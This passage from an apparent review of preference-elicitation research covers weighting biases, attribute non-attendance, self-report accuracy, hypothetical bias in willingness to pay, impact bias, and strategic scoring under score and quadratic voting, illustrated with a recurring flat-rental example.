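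Marttunen and colleagues found no evidence of the equalizing bias in real decisions, but their test would only detect weights that were almost the same. They collected 230 sets of weights from 61 environmental and energy decisions, and tested 96 of the sets for the bias. On average, the lowest weight for a main objective was 0.15 and the highest was 0.43, and the two were close to equal in only 5 percent of the sets. If people's true weights ran from 0.05 to 0.60 and they reported 0.15 to 0.43, the bias would be large and the test would miss it. Group averages are also hard to interpret because they tend towards equality, as Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998) point out in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*. If one person's weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and another's are 0.2 and 0.8, both averages are 0.5, even though neither person gave the attributes similar weights.

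Marttunen and colleagues found a problem with weighting one branch at a time. If one objective in a tree has two sub-objectives, another has five, and all seven matter equally, the second objective should get two and a half times the weight of the first. People tend not to allow for the number of sub-objectives, which the researchers call the asymmetry bias. In 71 percent of the 103 sets of weights suitable for this test, sub-objectives in the smallest branch had a higher average weight than those in the largest. In about a third of the sets, the two branches had roughly the same total weight. Analysts who group attributes to avoid equal weights within a long list may therefore end up with equal weights between branches. Balancing the branches would help, but only five of the 61 trees were balanced.

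### Ranges and stand-in measures

As the earlier example of rents showed, a weight should change with the range of its attribute. If value rises in a straight line, with kᵢ the value of one unit of attribute i and rᵢ the number of units between worst and best, the correct weight is:

wᵢ = kᵢrᵢ / Σⱼ kⱼrⱼ

When the range of rents halves, the renter's weight for rent should fall from 0.40 to 0.20/0.80 = 0.25. A renter who leaves it at 0.40 treats each euro as twice as important as before, relative to the other attributes.

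von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, varied the ranges and found that people adjusted their weights by less than the theory requires. This is the range insensitivity bias. It was smaller when the researchers inferred the weights by regression than when people stated the ratios between weights directly. One might expect people to answer with some familiar range in mind and ignore the one on the page, but weights based on such an intuitive range were no better than the rest.

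A wind farm case in the collection by Marttunen and colleagues suggests how large this bias can be. One participant gave seven times as much weight to a one-point difference in public acceptance, from 4.5 to 5.5 on a ten-point scale, as to a €117 million difference in investment. That could be a sincere trade-off, but the participant was more likely thinking about acceptance and cost in general. The usual remedy is to show the ranges in the question. In experiments cited by Marttunen and colleagues, this reduced the bias, as did training. But Montibeller and von Winterfeldt warn that even swing weighting, which builds the ranges into its questions, may not remove it.

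People can also give too much weight to proxies, attributes that stand in for something harder to measure. In an experiment by Fischer and colleagues (1987), summarised by Marttunen and colleagues, people judging ways to control pollution gave too much weight to emissions compared with illness, which was the reason for caring about emissions. A proxy's weight should be proportional to its effect on the real goal. If moving emissions from worst to best would achieve 30 percent of the full improvement in illness, emissions should get 30 percent of the weight that illness would get. Working that out takes expert knowledge, and people who lack it seem to treat the proxy as if it were the real goal. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt recommend asking people about illness and using a model to link it to emissions, which avoids the problem provided someone can build the model.

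### Objectives that people leave out

Leaving an attribute off the list gives it a weight of zero, which matters more than errors in the weights of the listed attributes. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked people to list their objectives for a decision that mattered to them, then showed them a fuller list and asked which items were relevant. In three studies, participants had left out nearly half of the objectives they later marked as relevant, and they rated the missing ones almost as important as the ones they had listed.

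The benchmark here is the set of objectives that people recognise as relevant when they see them listed. This is reasonable because remembering is harder than recognising, but seeing an objective on a list can also prompt people to endorse it. Few people shown "opportunity to learn" among the aims of a job will say that it is irrelevant, even if it would never affect their choice. A stricter test would measure whether the added objectives change what people choose and whether they are happier with the result.

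Prompts are the main remedy for omitted objectives. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt report that people produced fuller lists when researchers gave them general categories and challenged them to find more objectives. They also cite a simulation by Fry and colleagues in which leaving out more objectives did more harm. But longer lists bring back the earlier difficulties. Marttunen and colleagues found that in all ten real cases with more than twenty lowest-level objectives, over two-thirds of those objectives had weights of 0.05 or less. In three cases with long lists, the five to eight least important objectives together counted for as much as the most important one. An analyst who prompts for everything and then lets people spread points thinly may fix the omissions but give too much combined weight to minor objectives.

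### Attributes that respondents ignore

In the experiments so far, people stated their weights. In a choice survey, researchers estimate them from repeated choices, such as between flats described by rent and commute. The standard model assumes that the probability of choosing an option rises with its utility:

P(choose i) = exp(Vᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Vⱼ), with V = β₁ × rent + β₂ × minutes of commute + …

Each coefficient β is the weight on one unit of an attribute. A renter's willingness to pay for a shorter commute is the coefficient for a minute of commuting divided by the coefficient for a euro of rent. If the coefficients are −0.05 and −0.01, the renter would pay €5 more a month for each minute saved.

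The calculation assumes that respondents take every attribute into account. Attribute non-attendance means that a respondent ignores one, perhaps because the survey is long, the attribute seems unrealistic or they truly do not care about it. Researchers can ask respondents what they ignored, or infer it from the choices with a latent-class model. For two attributes the model has four classes of respondent: people who use both attributes, people who ignore rent, people who ignore the commute, and people who ignore both. The researcher fixes the coefficient of an ignored attribute at zero and keeps the other coefficients the same across classes. With πc as the share of people in class c, the probability of one person's whole series of answers is:

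P(answers) = Σc πc × Πt P(answer t | coefficients of class c)

A computer then finds the shares and coefficients that make the observed answers most likely. Someone who always picks the shorter commute, however high the rent, will probably end up in the class that ignores rent. Researchers can't observe the classes directly, and the number of classes doubles with each attribute, so they usually allow only some combinations.

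Non-attendance can greatly raise or lower the estimated willingness to pay. Suppose half the respondents ignore rent and the rest have the coefficients above. A model with one set of coefficients for everybody might put the rent coefficient near −0.005, which would double the estimated value of a saved minute to €10. The latent-class model would estimate €5 for those who considered rent and give no figure for the others, since their answers don't show what they would pay. Surveys in which many people ignore the price are therefore likely to overstate the money value of everything else. If half the respondents ignored the commute instead of rent, the model with one set of coefficients might give €2.50.

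The attributes that respondents say they ignored often differ from those that researchers infer they ignored, using models of their choices. Hess and Hensher (2010), in *Using conditioning on observed choices to retrieve individual-specific attribute processing strategies*, found such inconsistencies between people's choices and their answers to follow-up questions. Some of the mismatch may come from ambiguous wording, since "I ignored the rent" might mean that the renter never looked at it, that it rarely determined the choice, or that the rents on offer were all affordable. A respondent may also start to ignore an attribute halfway through the survey, which a single yes-or-no answer can't show.

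The models can also mislead. If the only alternative to the common coefficient is zero, people with a weak but real preference are put in the zero class. *It's not that I don't care, I just don't care very much* (Hess, Stathopoulos and colleagues, 2013) found that the apparent rate of non-attendance fell when preferences could also vary within classes. Even a true zero may be a real preference, as with a renter who doesn't mind noise.

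An estimate of attention also depends on how the researcher thinks people combine the attributes they notice. In *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes*, Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik (2026) give each attribute its own probability of receiving attention and compare two rules. One counts only the attributes on which an option ranks first and multiplies across attributes, while the other counts every rank and averages. In their example with three options and two attributes, with attention probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9, people choose nothing 78 percent of the time under the multiplying rule and 25 percent under the averaging rule. Under either rule, a researcher can recover the attention probabilities from choices, but only by seeing what people do when an option has just one attribute, which ordinary choice surveys do not show.

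People may also use an attribute as a cutoff and then ignore it. Gilbride and Allenby (2004), in *A Choice Model with Conjunctive, Disjunctive, and Compensatory Screening Rules*, modeled this by assuming that options that fail a screen are never chosen and that people choose among the rest by utility as usual. A conjunctive rule requires an acceptable level on every attribute in the screen, a disjunctive rule requires one on at least one attribute, and a compensatory rule requires a high enough total utility. In a survey about cameras, the model implied that 92 percent of respondents screened on one or more attributes.

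Screening makes weights hard to interpret. If a renter rejects every flat above €1,200 but hardly cares about rent below that, a model without screens will imply that the renter cares a good deal about every euro. It will underestimate how much rent matters to the renter around the limit and overestimate how much it matters among cheap flats. Like non-attendance, a screen is a simplification only if the renter would have accepted some of the rejected flats after looking at them properly, which researchers cannot determine from the choices alone.

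### Can people say how they chose?

If respondents misreport what they ignored, they may know little about their own weights. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little access to the causes of their judgments and explain them with plausible theories about what should have mattered. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position when asked for their reasons.

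Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, got a much more favourable result. Each participant made 100 choices, either between two homes to rent or between two films, and the researchers varied nine attributes of the options. Participants then reported the weight they had given each attribute and whether they had used any of three common shortcuts. The researchers fitted several models, some with shortcuts, to each person's choices and compared the best-fitting weights with the reported ones.

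| | Homes, same choices for all | Homes, different choices for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation of reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Same, without people who used one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Same, for each person's top three attributes only | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| People who reported their whole method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

Guessing would have given the right method about 17 percent of the time. Single-attribute users made up around half of the participants in the studies of homes, and they only had to name one attribute to get a perfect correlation. The row without them shows that the other participants' reports were nearly as accurate.

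People might have inferred their weights by remembering their choices, as an outsider could. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observer for accuracy. The observers' correlations were lower by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. The choosers' own reports explained twice as much of the variation in fitted weights as the observers' did for homes, and five times as much for films. Observers with a similar background to the chooser did no better than others, which counts against the idea that people merely apply theories about what people like themselves want. The researchers also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the correlation for homes. The average guess was 0.44, and only three people guessed as high as 0.80. Senior faculty were the furthest off, at 0.32.

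Older studies may have underestimated how accurately people report their own weights because they assumed that everyone weighs all the attributes. Morris and colleagues found that only 40 percent of participants did so. For the other 60 percent, a model that makes this assumption would estimate the wrong weights, and accurate reports would look inaccurate by comparison.

These results are compatible with the weighting experiments because they use a different benchmark. Morris and colleagues measured whether people can describe the choices they have just made, not whether those choices reflected everything they cared about. A renter who drastically simplifies the choice by looking only at rent, and says so, gets a perfect score. A correlation also doesn't show whether the reported weights are too equal. If someone's fitted weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and they report 0.40, 0.32 and 0.28, the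 correlation is exactly 1, even though the reported gap between the top and bottom attributes is less than half the fitted gap.

### Stated priorities and the answers people reward

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, examined much vaguer self-reports, using existing data from 1,396 people who had used AI chatbots. Participants first rated how important it was to them that an AI's answers were factual, safe, creative, fluent and so on. They then held a few conversations, in which up to four language models answered the same opening request and the participant scored each answer from 1 to 100. Chen and colleagues tested whether people who said they valued an attribute more also rewarded it more in their scores.

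The answer depended on how they measured the attribute. They first used simple features of the text, such as the density of numbers and names as a stand-in for being factual. A higher stated priority then raised the weight of the matching feature in people's scores by an average of 0.09 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. When they instead measured how strong each language model was on an attribute according to other participants, the average effect was 0.93 points. It fell to −0.06 when they deliberately paired priorities with the wrong attributes, so people were not simply rewarding models that were good in general.

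Answer length had the strongest link to the scores, although the survey had never asked about it. Answers one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher, other things being equal. People's relative priorities among the surveyed attributes did not predict how much they rewarded length, but their comments did. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones, and those who had asked for longer answers gave it more. The coding rules picked up only about a fifth of such requests, so this result comes from the most explicit ones.

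Several differences in the tasks could explain why people seem to know their weights in some studies but not in others. Morris and colleagues displayed nine attributes with clear levels and told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose. The chatbot users had to judge for themselves whether an answer was factual, and they had stated their priorities before seeing any answers. In the stockings study, the influence that people failed to report was not an attribute of the product. People may be able to report the weight of something they deliberately considered and still miss an influence they never noticed.

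The amount of data also differs. A hundred choices allow a fairly good estimate of one person's weights, but the chatbot users had a median of six conversations. When Chen and colleagues estimated each person's weights from two random halves of their conversations, the estimates correlated at only about 0.02, which is too unstable for any self-report to match. But noise cannot explain the whole gap, because the same scores were clearly linked to stated priorities once the researchers measured attributes through other people's perceptions.

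The two remaining explanations, the measure and the level of description, are hard to separate. The density of numbers and names was hardly related to whether people perceived an answer as factual, so a person could consistently reward factual answers and still seem to ignore them. The measure based on other people's perceptions is also imperfect, because it averages over many raters and the models' scores on the seven attributes were strongly correlated. "Factual" is also more abstract than "short", and the requests about length suggest that people report concrete preferences well when they have a reason to mention them. Chen and colleagues propose an experiment that would vary the attributes independently and ask about each one in both abstract and concrete terms. For now, the evidence favours a mismatch of measures over a general lack of self-knowledge, at least for attributes that people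 notice. An analyst who needs to know how much somebody values a short answer should ask about length, because a high rating for "helpful" will not show it.

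## Stated value against paid and experienced value

Researchers test whether a stated value is too high by comparing it with what people actually pay, or by comparing the happiness people expect from something with the happiness they later report. Participants in these studies mostly have nothing to gain from a high answer, unlike a negotiator who exaggerates on purpose or a user who pads a request for computer time. Participants may believe the high figure or give it because it has no consequences for them.

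### Surveys and real money

Willingness to pay is the most a person would give for something. Hypothetical bias is the gap between what people say they would pay and what they pay when the money is real, and researchers usually report it as a ratio:

ratio = stated willingness to pay / actual willingness to pay

If renters say they would pay €60 a month for a parking space but will pay only €40 when the landlord offers one, the ratio of stated to paid value is 1.5. A ratio of 1 means no bias.

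Economists have made such comparisons since at least 1972. The question gained legal importance after the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989, when lawyers had to work out the cost of protecting Alaska's wildlife and natural resources (Crane, 2018, *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to*). Early results varied with the type of good. People overstated what they would pay for hunting permits, for example, but not for pints of strawberries.

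Several meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, have since estimated the typical ratio of stated to paid value. *What Experimental Protocol Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values?* (List and Gallet, 2001) found that people overstated values by a factor of about three on average. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) included only studies that elicited stated and paid values by the same method, and found a median ratio of 1.35. *Understanding Hypothetical Bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018) is the largest of these meta-analyses, and Hu told Crane that people in it said they would spend about twice as much as they did. For consumer goods alone, *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2019) found an average overstatement of about 21 percent.

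| | Evidence | Stated value divided by paid value |
|---|---|---|
| List and Gallet | 29 studies | about 3 on average |
| Murphy and colleagues | 28 studies, 83 comparisons | mean 2.60, median 1.35 |
| Penn and Hu | 131 studies | about 2 on average |
| Schmidt and Bijmolt | 77 studies of consumer goods | about 1.2 on average |

The mean and median differ so much because a ratio can't fall below zero but can rise without limit. A few extreme results pull up the mean but hardly affect the median. The 83 ratios collected by Murphy and colleagues ran from 0.76 to 25.08, and dropping the highest would lower their mean from 2.60 to about 2.33. Dividing the average stated value in their data ($26.55) by the average paid value ($11.69) gives 2.27, a figure in which expensive goods count for more. Researchers sometimes leave out extreme results, a practice that *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical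 Bias* criticises as arbitrary.

*Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects* (Fitzgerald, 2026) gives the range of overstatement in meta-analyses as 35 to 200 percent. The lower figure is a median and the upper one a mean, so much of that range comes from the choice of average rather than from disagreement about how much people overstate.

None of these ratios describes an individual. Suppose ten people would each pay €10 for something. If all ten say they would pay €20, the ratio is 2. It is also 2 if nine of them say €10 and the tenth says €110. Halving every answer would correct all the answers in the first group, but in the second it would make nine accurate answers wrong and leave the tenth far too high.

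### What raises or lowers the ratio

Murphy and colleagues' main conclusion is that the bias grows with the stated amount. They predict a ratio of stated to paid value of about 1 for a stated $10, 1.5 for $21.50 and 2 for $32.50, which would make surveys about small sums fairly accurate. But the result depends on the model. Their simplest equation, which accounts for most of the variation, predicts that people who state $10 would pay about $4.90, a ratio of 2. Chance could also produce some of the pattern, because a study that happens to get unusually high answers will have both a high stated value and a high ratio.

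Public goods, such as cleaner air, may produce more bias than private goods, which a buyer takes home. List and Gallet found this difference, and it held when Murphy and colleagues re-examined the data. In Murphy and colleagues' own dataset, it was significant in only some models. List and Gallet also found that asking for a selling price produces more bias than asking for a buying price, but this result depended on two extreme results from one study. That study used an auction for the real values and an open question for the stated ones, so the difference in method may have caused part of the gap.

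The evidence is mixed on whether asking people to choose reduces overstatement. In the models that Murphy and colleagues fitted to all their data, people who chose among options or answered yes or no to a price paid about 60 percent more, for the same stated value, than people who answered in other ways. The difference fell to a little over 40 percent without the five highest ratios. Choices may reduce bias because they show people the alternatives, which makes them think about what else they could do with the money. Penn and Hu also found less bias in choice experiments. Schmidt and Bijmolt found the opposite for consumer goods, where values inferred from choices were overstated by more than prices that people stated directly. These collections cover different goods and compare choices with different methods, so they don't support general advice to ask for choices instead of prices.

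Researchers have long suspected that students give unreliable answers because they have little money of their own. Murphy and colleagues found more bias among students, but most of the students answered in classrooms or laboratories, so the difference could have come from the students or the setting. Using a much larger collection, Hu reported to Crane that students were no less reliable than anyone else.

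### A diabetes service offered and sold

*Eliciting Willingness to Pay Within the Health Sector Without Bias* describes a field experiment that tested stated against actual willingness to pay for a diabetes management service run by pharmacists. Some people were asked hypothetically whether they would buy the service at a given price, while others decided whether to buy it for real. A yes or no doesn't show the most a person would pay, so the researchers compared how often the two groups said yes.

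They also tested two remedies. In the certainty follow-up, people who said yes then reported how sure they were, and the researchers counted a yes only if the person was definitely sure. If 45 of 100 people say yes but only 30 are definitely sure, estimated demand drops from 45 to 30 percent. In the other remedy, people read a warning about inflated survey answers before giving their own.

*Eliciting Willingness to Pay without Bias* (Blumenschein, Blomquist and colleagues, 2008) found that people said yes to a hypothetical purchase more often than to a real one. Counting a hypothetical yes only when the person was definitely sure removed this bias, but warning people about it beforehand did not.

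Giving the two questions to separate groups prevents the first answer from influencing the second. Someone who has just said the service is worth $40 may feel obliged to pay $40, and will then look unbiased. Murphy and colleagues found smaller ratios in studies that asked the same people both questions, and thought a wish to be consistent might explain this.

### Warnings, certainty and consequences

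A cheap talk script warns respondents that people in surveys often say they will pay more than they do, and asks them to answer as if the money were real. *Mitigating hypothetical bias in choice Experiments* (Xhakollari, Asioli and Nayga, 2025) reprints a script about a product that 80 percent of respondents said they would buy and 43 percent bought once it went on sale. Other scripts remind respondents that money spent on one product is no longer available for others.

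Crane reports that, across the studies in Penn and Hu's 2018 collection, scripts reduced the gap between stated and real spending by 41 percent, certainty follow-ups by 99 percent, and telling people that their answers mattered by 95 percent. These figures come from comparisons across many studies that also differed in their goods, methods and respondents, so the remedies may not account for all of the reduction.

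*Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias* (Penn and Hu, 2019), a later meta-analysis of 67 studies by the same two economists, found that scripts lower stated values by about 20 percent. The two results are consistent. If people state twice what they would pay, a 20 percent reduction lowers the ratio of stated to paid value from 2 to 1.6, which removes 40 percent of the gap. If the ratio is 1.35, as in the median comparison above, it falls to 1.08, which removes more than three-quarters of the gap. At a ratio of 1.2, the same reduction would push the stated value below the paid one.

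Tests of individual scripts are less encouraging. Among 12 choice experiments that tested a script and published its wording, Xhakollari and colleagues counted three in which the script worked, four with mixed results and five in which it failed. The successful scripts were not clearly longer or more complete than the others. One failure involved mandarin oranges, for which stated and real choices didn't differ in the first place, so there was no bias to remove. This agrees with Penn and Hu's 2019 meta-analysis, which found that scripts have a larger effect when the bias is larger.

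Some of the successes are also hard to interpret. In an experiment on chicken and beef, half the participants read a script, and they stated lower values than the other half for every attribute of the chicken and some attributes of the beef. But nobody paid, so there were no real payments to check the answers against. Respondents who are warned that people usually overstate know which way to adjust, and they may lower an answer that was already accurate. Xhakollari and colleagues therefore call for experiments with three groups: one with a script, one without, and one that pays. An earlier study of apples had all three. Its script lowered stated values significantly for only one attribute and didn't remove the bias completely.

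Certainty follow-ups allow finer adjustment, since the researcher decides how sure a respondent must be. On a scale from 1 to 10, counting only yes answers with a certainty of 10 will give a lower value than counting all those with a certainty of 7 or more. But the right cutoff is the one that produces values matching real payments, and researchers run hypothetical surveys mainly when they can't observe those payments. They must use a cutoff that worked for some other good and hope that it also works for the one they are studying.

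The remaining remedy is consequentiality, which means that respondents believe their answers may influence a decision and that everyone will have to pay if the proposal passes. Suppose a town asks residents whether it should build a park that would cost every household €50 in tax. A household that values the park at €70 gains if the proposal passes, and one that values it at €30 loses, so neither can do better than to answer truthfully if it holds these beliefs. If the town instead asks how much the park is worth to them, a household that wants the park and doesn't expect to be billed for the amount it names has a strong incentive to name a huge one.

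*Truth in Consequentiality* derives the conditions under which people answer a series of yes-or-no survey questions truthfully. In its field experiment, some decisions were financially binding and others had no direct financial consequences. The results suggest that people can answer truthfully without paying on the spot, as long as they believe their answers have more than a weak chance of influencing policy.

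In *Understanding the consequences of consequentiality*, Vossler and Watson (2013) surveyed verified voters in a community that was about to hold a referendum on a conservation programme funded by a property tax surcharge. Most respondents did not know about the referendum. Compared with the results in each precinct, the survey predicted too few yes votes, but the difference disappeared among respondents who thought their answers could affect policy.

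So an answer without consequences can be too low as well as too high. But the study relied on respondents' own judgment of whether the survey mattered. People who trust surveys to influence their local government may also be more willing to pay taxes to it, which would raise their answers for reasons unrelated to honesty.

### An inflated total and the value of an attribute

An analyst often needs to know how much value one feature adds to an option, rather than what the whole option is worth. The usual ratio doesn't show this. Fitzgerald separates experiments that measure an average value from those that measure the effect of a change, such as adding a sustainability label to a food product. The table gives two invented cases.

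| | Stated, no label | Stated, label | Paid, no label | Paid, label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | €4 | €5 | €2 | €3 |
| Case B | €3 | €5 | €4 | €4 |

In case A, people greatly overstate the value of the food, but the label adds €1 whether or not they pay. In case B, the average value is €4 in both conditions, so the usual test shows no bias, even though people say the label is worth €2 and pay nothing extra for it.

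Fitzgerald reanalysed three experiments that had varied both a treatment and whether the stakes were real. The bias that hypothetical stakes caused in the average outcome was often a poor guide to the bias they caused in the treatment's effect, and the two sometimes had opposite signs. Several recent studies have found no significant average difference between real and hypothetical stakes, but Fitzgerald argues that this doesn't show payment is unnecessary. Attribute weights are also differences in value, so the same applies to them. A person can exaggerate the value of every flat and still trade rent against commuting time correctly, or value the flats correctly on average and get the trade-off wrong.

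### Whether payment reveals true value

Murphy and colleagues explicitly assume that cash payments are an unbiased measure of true willingness to pay. For public goods that assumption is doubtful. A resident may value a tree in a shared courtyard at €50, say so in a survey, and then give only €20 when someone collects donations, because the neighbours may pay for the rest. The ratio of stated to paid value is then 2.5, even though the survey answer was accurate. Vossler and Watson, in *The role of consequentiality in the external validation of stated preference methods*, list this as a weakness of traditional experiments, in which the "real" payment for a public good often gives people no incentive to reveal their value. This free riding may also partly explain why some meta-analyses found a larger bias for public goods.

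Paid value can also be higher than true value. Hu told Crane that the twofold gap might be an underestimate, because the "real" spending took place in experiments and some participants knew that researchers were watching. If people give more to look good, their stated values will seem less inflated than they are. A referendum avoids the temptation to let others pay, since a tax binds everyone, but it shows only whether a household's value is above or below the cost.

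Real payment is most convincing as a benchmark for private goods that people know well and buy under ordinary conditions. Schmidt and Bijmolt found that the average gap between stated and paid value for these goods is also much smaller than the well-known factors of two and three.

### Expected happiness and later happiness

A renter may say a view is worth an extra €200 a month, pay that much for it, and stop noticing it within a few months. A study would show no hypothetical bias, because the stated value matches the payment. But if true utility means how the renter's life goes in the flat, both figures were too high.

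Impact bias is the tendency to overestimate how strongly or for how long an event will affect one's feelings. *Location, Location, Location* (Dunn, Wilson and Gilbert, 2003) studied it in university students whose housing was assigned by lottery. Before moving, the students predicted how happy they would be in the various houses, and after living there they reported how happy they were. They had expected to be much happier in the desirable houses than in the undesirable ones, but students in both kinds were about equally happy. When making their predictions, they had put too much weight on features such as location and too little on the social life that all the houses offered.

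The lottery is a strength of the study because the students did not choose where to live. If they had, those who cared most about location might have taken the best-placed houses, and the comparison would have mixed the effect of the house with differences between the students. The ratings could still hide a real difference, because students who have got used to a shabby house may rate an ordinary week 6 out of 7 when they would once have rated it 5.

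*Does Living in California Make People Happy?* (Schkade and Kahneman, 1998) is the best-known demonstration of a related error. Schkade and Kahneman asked about 2,000 students in the Midwest and Southern California to rate either their own satisfaction with life or that of a similar student in one of the two regions. Students in both regions were equally satisfied, but those who rated someone else expected Californians to be more satisfied because of differences in climate and cultural opportunities. Schkade and Kahneman call this a focusing illusion, in which people give an easily noticed difference more weight in a judgment than it has in everyday life.

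The illusion is a simplification that produces an overstatement. People comparing California with Ohio think about sunshine and forget work, friends and money, which fill most days in both places. This doesn't necessarily change which state they prefer, since sunshine may be a real advantage, but it exaggerates the difference between the two, which matters when they decide how much salary to give up for the move. The study did not follow anyone who moved, so it compares what people believe about others with what those others report, not a person's forecast with how their own move turned out.

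### The dispute over impact bias

Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) argued in *Accuracy and Artifact* that part of the bias comes from the questions. In a typical study, researchers ask people how they will feel *in general* if their candidate loses an election, then ask them after the election how they feel in general, without mentioning the result. Levine and colleagues found that most people take the earlier question to mean how they will feel *about* the loss, so their predictions and later reports describe different feelings.

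Levine and colleagues had participants predict, and later report, their feelings about an event and their feelings in general. The event was an election in one study and an exam grade in another. Participants accurately predicted how intense their feelings about the event would be, but they overestimated the intensity of their feelings in general when the later question didn't mention the event. Explaining what the question meant reduced the overestimate.

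In *The Impact Bias Is Alive and Well* (2013), Wilson and Gilbert replied that Levine and colleagues had overlooked much of the evidence that people overestimate the intensity of their feelings. The two sides disagree less about duration than about initial intensity. Asking people how they feel about an event also poses a problem, because the question makes them think of it again. If people overestimate the effect of a lost election because they imagine thinking about it constantly, a question that reminds them of it will make their predictions look accurate, even though they still rely on the overestimate when they make plans.

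For someone who elicits utilities, the dispute affects the explanation for an overstated answer more than the risk of getting one. A renter asked how happy flat B will make them may answer with how pleased they will be whenever they think about the flat, and they may be right about that. The answer is still too high if the analyst treats it as the flat's effect on an ordinary day. On Levine and colleagues' account, a clearer question should lower the figure, whereas a renter with a real focusing illusion would need a reminder of everything else that fills the day.

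### Wanting an option and weighing its attributes

The researchers did not vary how much people wanted the thing in any of these studies, so the overstatement could come from desire, inattention, politeness or a misunderstood question. Evidence that desire itself distorts judgment is strongest for forecasts. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt cite experiments on games of chance in which people thought an outcome more likely because they wanted it, and studies of projects whose planners underestimated the cost or completion time. A renter who is too hopeful about a promised tram line will overvalue a flat near the stop, even if their weights for rent and commute are accurate.

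For the "desirability of options" bias, Montibeller and von Winterfeldt cite anecdotal evidence from risk assessments at Defra, the British environment department, but it concerns probabilities and impacts rather than weights. Experiments from the decade before their review bear more directly on weights. Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak (2004), in *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction*, asked people about features of jobs before and during a choice between two offers. As people came to prefer one offer, their views of the features, and of how much each mattered, shifted in its favour.

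Desire could explain that pattern, but people may also be making their reasons fit together so that they can decide. In *Constructed Criteria*, Uhlmann and Cohen (2005) varied which candidate people would favour while keeping the qualifications the same. Participants judged male and female applicants for stereotypically male or female jobs, such as police chief. They decided that the job required whatever qualifications the favoured applicant happened to have, but they did not credit that applicant with better qualifications.

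This is the best evidence here that a preference for an option can change the weights, although the participants were setting criteria for a job, not reporting what they wanted for themselves. A prejudice about who should be police chief may also work differently from wanting a particular flat. The bias disappeared when participants committed to the criteria before they learned the applicants' sex. The renter could do the same by setting the weights for rent, commute, size and noise before the first viewing, using only the ranges on offer.

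## Deliberate exaggeration on rating scales, with points and in negotiation

Overstating a preference is rational rather than biased when a false report gets a better result than a true one and has no greater downside. A renter can face this situation when a household chooses a flat by combining several people's reports.

### Why scores move to the ends of the scale

*Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024) describes score voting, in which voters score every option from 0 to a maximum, usually 5 or 10. The option with the highest total wins. Suppose the renter and two flatmates vote on flats A, B and C, and the renter's true values are 6, 10 and 0. The renter's best tactic depends on which flat is A's closest rival.

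| | Flat A | Flat B | Flat C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **B is the rival:** flatmates' scores | 14 | 9 | 12 | |
| Total if the renter is honest | 20 | 19 | 12 | A |
| Total if the renter gives A 0 | 14 | 19 | 12 | B |
| **C is the rival:** flatmates' scores | 8 | 3 | 16 | |
| Total if the renter is honest | 14 | 13 | 16 | C |
| Total if the renter gives A 10 | 18 | 13 | 16 | A |

The renter has no reason to change the scores for B and C. A higher score for the favourite can only help it win, and a lower score for the worst flat can only help it lose. An extra point for A helps if it puts A ahead of C and hurts if it puts A ahead of B:

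expected gain from one more point for A = 6 × p(A beats C) − 4 × p(A beats B)

Each p is the chance that the extra point makes that difference, 6 is how much better A is than C, and 4 is how much worse A is than B. If the result is positive, the renter should give A a 10, and if it is negative, a 0. This assumes that each point is about equally likely to matter, which is reasonable in a large vote. In a household of three, a score in between may be safer.

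From a vote full of such scores, the analyst can learn which options people support but little about how strongly they support them. Lowering the scores wouldn't correct the exaggeration, because the same renter overstates flat A in one case and understates it in the other.

### Budgets, rising prices and payment

With a fixed budget of points, people can give one question a higher score only by giving others lower scores. They can still gain by exaggerating if each extra vote uses the same number of points. Suppose a voter has 100 points to divide between two yes-or-no questions, cares about them in the ratio 4 to 3, and thinks a vote is equally likely to matter on either. Splitting the points honestly, 57 to 43, is worth 4 × 57 + 3 × 43 = 357, but putting them all on the first question is worth 400, so the voter will seem not to care about the second question at all. Wharton's business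 students also once bid for courses from a fixed budget of points, though in an auction the best bid also depends on how many points it takes to win each course.

Quadratic voting charges v² credits for v votes, so each further vote on a question costs more than the last. With 100 credits, the same voter does best by casting 8 votes on the first question and 6 on the second. These votes cost 64 + 36 = 100 credits and are worth 4 × 8 + 3 × 6 = 50, while casting all ten affordable votes on the first question would be worth only 40. The votes are in the ratio 4 to 3, which matches the voter's true values.

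Payment works in a similar way. Suppose a resident values new bicycle lanes at $400 and thinks each vote has a 1 percent chance of deciding the matter, so a vote is worth $4. The first vote costs $1 and each additional vote costs $2 more than the one before, so the resident should buy two. Someone who values the lanes at $800 should buy four. If the first resident exaggerates and also buys four, the two extra votes cost $12 but are worth only $8 to that resident.

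This only works if voters have similar beliefs about their influence. According to *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting*, Lalley and Weyl (2018) showed that the quadratic price leads to the best total outcome when everyone agrees on the chance that one more vote will change the result. If the voter with 100 credits thinks a vote is twice as likely to change the result on the second question, the best split is about 5.5 votes on the first and 8.3 on the second, even though the second matters less to the voter. Friends can also get around the quadratic price by splitting votes among themselves, since ten votes cost one person 100 credits but cost ten people only 10 in total.

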